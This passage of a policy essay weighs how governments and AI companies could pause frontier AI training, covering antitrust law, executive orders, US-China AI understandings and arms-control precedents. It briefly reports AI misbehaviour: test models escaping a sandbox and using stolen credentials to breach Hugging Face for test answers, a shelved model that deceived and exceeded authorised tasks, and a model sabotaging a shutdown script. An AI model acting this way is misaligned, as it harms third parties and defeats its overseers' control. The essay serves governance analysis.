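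To halt training, Chinese officials could summon executives, work through the Party committees inside companies, or use the state's shareholdings. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The state also controls the electricity grid and the approval of large building projects.

Beijing can move quickly against private companies. On 2 November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group. Ant's shares were due to begin trading on 5 November, in what was expected to be the largest share sale in history. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, and Ant did not sue.

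A government can issue an order quickly and still not get full compliance. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which, like AI, relies on warehouses of computers that use a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that by January 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was happening in China again, much of it covertly.

Foreigners may never see such an order, because officials can give it orally or classify it. In June 2025 several Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exam, to prevent cheating. People abroad learned of this because users posted the chatbots' explanations online. Users would see no such sign of a halt to training.

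An American order would be slower and easier to defeat, but much easier to monitor from abroad. Companies would fight it in open court, and their filings would probably reveal much about what they had stopped doing.

### Can companies agree to stop?

A company's managers can halt its training without asking the government, but antitrust law becomes a problem when competitors agree to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms under the rule of reason. But they ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could find a coordinated pause illegal *per se*.

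Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would pause similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk would be low if each company decided for itself whether to pause, because the companies would have no agreement. It would be highest if they formally agreed to pause. A third version falls between these two. Each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

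Commitments, notification, checking and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also be evidence of an agreement. A safety defence might not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would risk years of litigation to find out, and triple damages if it lost.

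Competitors may legally watch each other and behave alike. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that an antitrust lawsuit cannot proceed on parallel behaviour without facts suggesting an agreement. If Google stopped a training run for its own reasons and OpenAI then did the same, that would generally be legal.

### Inviting a rival to match

Osgood wanted the first mover to announce its step and invite a response. When a company does this, the invitation creates a legal risk. In a case decided in 1939, a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose certain terms on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan. It was enough that each knew the others had been invited and then went along with it.

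A company can face legal action for inviting a rival to coordinate, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only major rival how they could end a price war. Valassis settled the case.

| What the company does | Likely antitrust risk |
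|---|---|
| Stops for its own reasons and invites nobody | Low |
| Stops and asks the government to require rivals to stop | Low, because the law protects lobbying |
| Stops and publicly invites rivals to match it | Uncertain, and higher if they talk privately and then stop too |
| Promises to stop if its rivals do | Higher, because each company's choice depends on the others' |
| Signs a pausing agreement with rivals | Highest |
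| Stops because a valid statute requires it | Very low |

The law therefore treats conditional pledges more harshly than the mostly unconditional kind Bush made. Anthropic's statement in June 2026 was conditional, saying that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. OpenAI's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, contains an older conditional pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if it came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

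In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed in public to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit alleges harm to paying subscribers. Days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Talks about safety don't prove that the companies agreed to slow down, but the plaintiffs could ask about them in the case.

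### Proposed exemptions

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Officials in Washington criticized his request for antitrust permission. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption, because the regulations could keep new competitors out (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration itself later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

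Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a statutory exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors for the first time since 2000. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue.

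Guidance would help with shared testing and the exchange of safety information. It would give a pause much less protection, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. In March 2026 Lawfare published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour, perhaps modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. But an exemption for sharing information would not cover an agreement to stop development.

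The Defense Production Act might already allow AI companies to agree on restraint. It lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to hold back AI would be new, and a court might rule that the act does not extend that far, but Congress would not need to pass a new exemption. The act would not protect companies abroad, and European Union law expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development", though it allows exceptions.

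### A six-month halt, step by step

Suppose that on 1 September 2028 a president announces that American companies must not train any model using more than 10^26 FLOP for six months, and invites China to do the same. A speech would not bind the companies, so the president also signs an executive order that relies on emergency powers.

| | First day | If a court blocks the order | If a new president revokes it |
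|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Must stop | Must stop if a separate internal order still applies | May resume |
| Company with a halt clause in a federal contract | Bound by the order and the contract | Bound by the contract, if the clause is valid | Bound until the clause ends |
| Company with no such clause | Bound by the order | Free to train | Free to train |
| Company that made its own public pledge | Bound by the order | Free to change course, but not to lie about it | The same |
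| Companies that also agreed with one another to stop | Bound by the order | Exposed to antitrust suits if they stay stopped together | The same |

On the first day, few if any companies would have a halt clause in their contracts, because the government would still have to add one. The government would therefore rely mainly on the order itself. A company that ignored the order would risk penalties, so most would probably stop and challenge it in court.

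If the case moved as fast as Truman's, a district judge would rule by about 22 September and the Supreme Court by 26 October, less than two weeks before the presidential election. A judge could also suspend the order within days. Once the order was blocked, any company that kept its training paused would be doing so by choice. It could announce that it was resuming and start again, but if it falsely told customers or investors that it was still paused, it could face a fraud or consumer protection case.

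Companies that had agreed to stay paused together would face the most antitrust risk. Suppose 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a jury decided that the agreement had made the service worth 10 percent less for six months. The $240 million loss would be tripled to $720 million in damages, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company. The president could probably keep federal enforcers away, since a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. But the president could not stop the subscribers or a state from suing.

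Even if the order survived in court, a new president could revoke it on taking office on 20 January 2029, with 40 days of the halt left. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he told officials to undo the measures taken under it.

A statute would be more reliable at each stage. It would bind all companies from the day it took effect, protect them from antitrust claims for obeying it, and remain law after the election unless Congress repealed it. A new president might still enforce it weakly, though, and passing it could take longer than the six months the president wanted.

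Beijing could follow all of this in the news, and it might reasonably wait for the Supreme Court, and then for the election, before deciding whether to match the halt. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, but he had no reason to wonder whether a court would overturn Bush's order to take bombers off alert.

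## What restraint have governments and AI companies already shown without a treaty?

Since late 2024, American officials have announced three understandings with Beijing about AI. American developers have also held back models, stopped some training and restricted access to dangerous findings. The 1991 exchange suggests three tests for these cases: whether someone gave something up, whether they invited a rival to match it, and whether a rival did. A case can fail these tests and still be worthwhile. For example, a developer that withholds a faulty model makes the world a little safer even if no one else does the same, although this does not slow its rivals.

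### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first such agreement between them and notes that China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

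The United States, Britain and France had already declared that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons by May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China made one six months later in the Lima agreement with the United States, but Russia took no part in that agreement.

So there was an invitation and a match, but neither side gave up much. The month before, Biden had issued a memorandum forbidding his agencies to take humans out of nuclear decisions, and nothing suggests that Xi wanted to hand those decisions to a machine. The wording also covers only the decision itself, not software that warns of an attack or recommends targets, which could strongly influence a leader who has only minutes to decide.

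### The September channel and the November dialogue

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The next day both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree*. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News (2026) judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

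China and the United States described the talks differently. China described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Most of the details have come from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the table separates them from what both governments have published.

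| Subject | Published by both governments | Added by Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | It will discuss risks and benefits, and meet in or by November | It should cover testing before release and human control |
| Incident channel | It will exist | Each side will quickly warn the other of serious incidents |
| Military decisions | Nothing specific | Humans will always take part |

The channel requires neither side to give up any capability. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*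 that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, but a week later the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and neither of two Xinhua accounts of their meeting mentions a session of the dialogue. *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for more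 communication about AI safety. The longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, among the fields for closer cooperation.

By 5 December neither side had publicly confirmed a November round of talks. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as that round.

### Humans in military decisions

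The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the understanding in two ways, saying that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a human.

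The broader promise would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, where armed forces have strong reasons to want speed. The narrower one would cover little more than the decision to start a battle, which generals are unlikely to leave to software. Gorbachev's failure to define "central storage" caused years of argument, and leaving "major" undefined could do the same.

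The Chinese accounts don't confirm either version. They report Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It did not slow the competition either. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead.

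### Anthropic's restricted model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at finding security flaws, and declined to release it to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which is sceptical of the company's motives, reports that Anthropic instead gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By June it had expanded this scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

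Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, but continued development. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic invited other companies to use the model, including its direct rival Google, but does not seem to have asked them to withhold their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI later appeared to match Anthropic's restraint by delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 and dividing it into restricted tiers, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the government forced the delay after officials judged the model's abilities similar to those behind earlier restrictions on Anthropic. The government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos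 5 for several weeks under export controls.

These episodes show that rivals can face similar limits within weeks of each other. But officials imposed those limits, and they had no such power over Chinese developers.

### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

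Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describes a pause in only "parts" of OpenAI's frontier development. OpenAI has not said how long the pause lasted or which training runs it affected. It also deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 3 September, about six weeks after the disclosure, it released GPT-6 Astra.

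OpenAI therefore gave up some training time, but it did not publicly ask anyone else to pause, and no rival announced a similar pause. Outsiders had no evidence of the pause beyond OpenAI's own statement.

The breach also exposed a weakness in the planned incident channel, because a government can't warn Beijing promptly about an incident if the developer doesn't know it caused one. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

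OpenAI showed restraint of another kind in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his AI newsletter, *AI #195* (2026).

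Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a rival could read the decision to shelve it as ordinary quality control. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, and competitors gained some time to sell their own models.

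### The cryptography statement

In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. The agency also wanted a small team working with it to handle any further research.

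The companies replied publicly on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

This is the closest two leading developers have come to matched restraint, because both accepted similar limits at the same time. But neither had moved first and waited for the other, and the government had already asked both for more. Keeping an attack secret also protects people only until someone else discovers it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She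 favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research.

| Case | What did anyone give up? | Was there an invitation to match it? | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, 2024 | Very little | Yes, from American officials | Yes, in words |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No capability | The governments agreed it together | Both announced it |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Only by Bessent's account |
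| Claude Mythos Preview | General sales for a time | None known | OpenAI faced similar limits, under government pressure |
| OpenAI's training pause | Some training time | No | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | No | None known |
| Cryptography findings | Wider access to them | The NSA had asked both companies for a pause | Two companies acted together |

No case passes all three tests. Governments have matched one another's restraint where they gave up the least. The companies that gave up something of commercial value did so for their own reasons and did not ask a rival to follow.

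### What company policies say about rivals

Each of the three leading American developers has a written safety policy, and each reserves the option to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, determine that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

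The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. The company presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The original version, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a weaker one, to try to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead. The company could continue if a rival was close behind.

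These clauses are a little like tit-for-tat, except that the retaliation hardly hurts the rival that defected. When a developer weakens its safeguards because a rival did, most of the added danger falls on the public, so the threat gives competitors little reason to behave better.

The companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached the limits they set. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed that line, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

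### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces it in full. The employees warned that automated research might make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier".

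The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later.

The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

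Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI limited its endorsement to the belief that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said his company had helped shape the wording.

Signatories could agree to the request while disagreeing about the danger, which helps explain why so many employees of rival companies signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could well wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thought it was about as strong as it could be while still attracting those names. The letter did not commit anyone to restraint, but a government that wanted to negotiate a slowdown now has public evidence that senior people at several developers would help to prepare one.

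### Why Anthropic won't pause alone

Anthropic had argued on 4 June, in its report *When AI Builds Itself*, that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause because competitors would carry on. The company that stopped would fall behind technically and commercially, and the wider danger would remain. As Fudan University summarises the argument, a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective ways to check that they had done so. Those laboratories would have to include both American and Chinese developers.

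Critics questioned the report's timing. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before the report, after investors valued the company at $965 billion, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the report. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. Anthropic may have had a commercial motive, but its argument is mostly sound, because if several developers are within months of each other, removing one delays the most dangerous models by only those months.

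A company that stops alone still removes the risk from its own next model, and that risk is largest when the company leads the field. OpenAI had this kind of reason to pause in July because its own models had caused the breach, and it did not need a rival to join it.

The argument also leaves out the chance that a rival might pause too. In the calculation with Axelrod's payoffs, a short pause was worth trying even if a rival was unlikely to match it, provided the company could restart without lasting harm. Anthropic evidently thinks the harm would last, and it may be right in a market where new models appear every few months. Publicly inviting rivals to pause also carries some antitrust risk. This leaves developers in the deadlock Osgood described, with each promising to move if the others do. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, said that no individual actor is willing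 to stop unilaterally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A conditional promise is worth more if outsiders can tell when its conditions have been met, and two companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, would have access much like that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

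OpenAI followed about a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is closer to a matched step than anything in the table above, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons for taking it. It is a step towards openness, but it doesn't require either company to build anything more slowly.

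In its first results, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR published these findings even though they were awkward for its host, so its role is probably more than symbolic.

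The Chinese government would still have good reasons to doubt METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers, including Chinese companies, to speed up. The government would therefore have to accept the conclusion without seeing the best support for it. A pause would raise the same problem, because evidence that a company had stopped a promising line of research might also show its rivals which line was promising.

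Bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. China also did not choose any of these evaluators. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union sent its own inspectors to American sites rather than relying on an American nonprofit. The evaluators also can't see secret government projects or developers that have not invited them.

They may be more useful between the companies themselves. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to notice if one slowed down and the other did not. Its confidentiality terms would determine whether it could tell either company.

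## Is the speed of unilateral pledges worth the ease of reversing them?

Like START, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took years to conclude. It took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect, according to *The Scramble*, a September 2026 essay on how a president might quickly slow frontier AI.

AI would change a great deal during five years of talks. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Parshall assumes, a developer could end up training a model within the agreed compute cap that would have needed 243 times as much compute when the talks began.

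*The Scramble* expects the decisive weeks to resemble the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy managed over 13 days with about 15 advisers. Officials would improvise an interim deal with China in two to four weeks, to gain about three months. They would verify it with spies, satellites and inspections, because the government would not trust newer tools it had never used. Meanwhile, it would spend heavily on those tools so that a lasting agreement could rely on them.

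This interim deal needs China's consent, so it is not purely unilateral. But the author thinks the United States could begin parts of it alone because it has a lead. Estimates of that lead differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says a solo American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke puts the gap at seven. *The Scramble* guesses 10 to 14 months, reasoning that Chinese developers would progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. A three-month halt would use up half of a six-month lead, but less than a third of a ten-month one.

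Flexibility also matters, because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. A government that had set its own cap too high could lower it immediately, while the parties to a treaty would have to agree on an amendment. But this flexibility helps only if evidence of the danger arrives in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), doubts that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late to act. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open. The best answer to this objection is that a government can make a pledge now and negotiate something stronger while the pledge lasts.

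### What a rival's answer reveals

A first step also gives evidence of what the rival wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to want mutual restraint or a race. If Beijing wants restraint, there is an 80 percent chance it will match a visible step. If it wants a race, there is still a 30 percent chance it will match the step, to gain time or goodwill. A match should then raise Washington's estimate that Beijing wants restraint from 50 to 73 percent, and a refusal should lower it to 22 percent.

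A rival's matching restraint is informative only if others can see it and the rival gives something up. China might not have planned any training runs above the American cap for the next three months anyway. Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both sides have reached similar stages of modernisation, and an American lead makes that harder.

An initial refusal can also be a misleading sign of what a government will do later. Reagan's officials rejected Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, yet the two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 they agreed to begin full negotiations.

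### What could go wrong

The most obvious weakness of a pledge is that it can end overnight, perhaps before a rival notices. Leaving a treaty takes longer, but often only by months. Finke records that a party to the Biological Weapons Convention can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. A pledge can also promise notice, although no law would enforce that promise.

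Russia's conduct after the INF Treaty gives this reply some support. In February 2019, the day after the United States announced its withdrawal, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. It publicly ended the promise in August 2025 and put its new Oreshnik missile on duty in Belarus that December. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, thinks the promise somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He also mentions the argument that Russia held back only because it lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile before the promise began.

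A more serious worry is that a side that cheats might gain a lead the honest side could never close. Better models help to build their successors, so a few months of secret work could matter more in AI than in weapons. The best safeguard is to keep each pledge shorter than the first mover's lead. If American developers are seven months ahead and stop for three, a rival that cheats from the first day should still be behind when they resume. This works only for the side that is ahead, and only if it has judged its lead correctly. It also can't be repeated often, because two three-month halts that the rival didn't match would cut the seven-month lead to one month.

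A weak pledge might also reduce the pressure for a verified agreement. Leaders could announce a halt, enjoy the praise and never arrange inspections. The two governments never wrote their 1991 promises on tactical weapons into a binding agreement, but complacency was probably not the main reason, because Washington had refused to negotiate over those weapons.

Other unilateral steps did help to produce treaties. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, less than two and a half years after Nixon renounced biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill credit Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, which the United States did not match, with helping to make possible a joint US-Soviet experiment in measuring nuclear tests. Both countries then ratified two older treaties limiting such tests. In both cases officials were negotiating while the restraint lasted or soon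 afterwards.

### The positions in the debate

Few writers have applied the 1991 initiatives to AI directly. The works Hatz reviews include comparisons with the NPT and with US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. One, by Ding, concludes that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. The closest arguments about AI address a slightly different question.

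In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a method close to that of 1991. They want American and Chinese experts to compare how they test models and guard against cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable software. Each government would then act on its own. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions. They say the two governments negotiated the timing of that announcement but not the policy itself.

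They are also more cautious than Bush was. They rule out one side restraining its AI development only because the other agrees to do the same, and they would postpone limits on releases until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. Recent experience supports low expectations. For talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into disputes about politics and trade.

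*The Scramble* is bolder and proposes starting with a "minimum viable slapdash deal". The essay is partly a reply to people who want the United States to make no deal with China until elaborate technical checks exist. Their caution is understandable, because a rival has a strong motive to cheat, and a halt that only honest developers observe could leave the most reckless ones in front.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much checking a reliable halt might need. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It also sets out gradual stages from the present to the full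 agreement, so countries could begin before everything is in place.

Waiting for full verification protects a country against cheating but delays restraint. *The Scramble* predicts that most of the money and talent for building verification tools will arrive only after a government has decided to act.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written in July for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China favours it because American institutions would obey an agreement while the Communist Party made sure that China did not, and because China is behind and so gains from slowing everyone else down. They also think it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They cite German violations of the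 Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the poor Soviet record of compliance.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China the inputs to AI. The United States and its allies dominate advanced chips and the tools for making them, and they have much of the expertise. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want strict export controls to preserve it.

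Their legal argument is weaker against a pledge than against a treaty, because a pledge alone would not bind American companies in court. Washington could also drop a pledge the day it caught China cheating, so the ease of reversal that worries other critics would protect the United States. But these critics' argument about China catching up is stronger against a pledge, because China could gain from an American halt without promising anything.

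Denial is hard to enforce too. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also report that an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such models is very important. Yet export controls do nothing about a dangerous American model, and Dodge and Hochberg's advice to go as fast as possible could make one more likely.

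Export controls can also be compatible with restraint. IFP wants tighter controls partly because a longer American lead would provide more time and leverage for managing automated AI research. A longer lead would also make a unilateral halt safer, though China would have more reason to suspect that the halt was meant to keep it behind.

### Would a rival believe the promise?

A first mover must also persuade its rival that it will keep its word after AI has made it stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the hardest version of this problem, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They are unsure that this is possible, but a rival that feared it might attack to prevent it. So they ask how the United States could credibly promise never to use such power to threaten another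 country's survival. That promise is about using AI, but a pledge to limit building it would face many of the same obstacles.

A penalty that deters the United States today might do little to deter it once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They use "type shift" for the danger that the people in charge, or their aims, will change, as when a president sincerely promises restraint and then loses an election.

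These problems weaken most costly signals. Breaking a public promise can damage a leader's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Paying a large sum upfront doesn't help much either. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a government that would never abuse its power, and 250 to one that would, because it could later dominate its rivals. The aggressive government would then be willing to pay any amount that the restrained one would.

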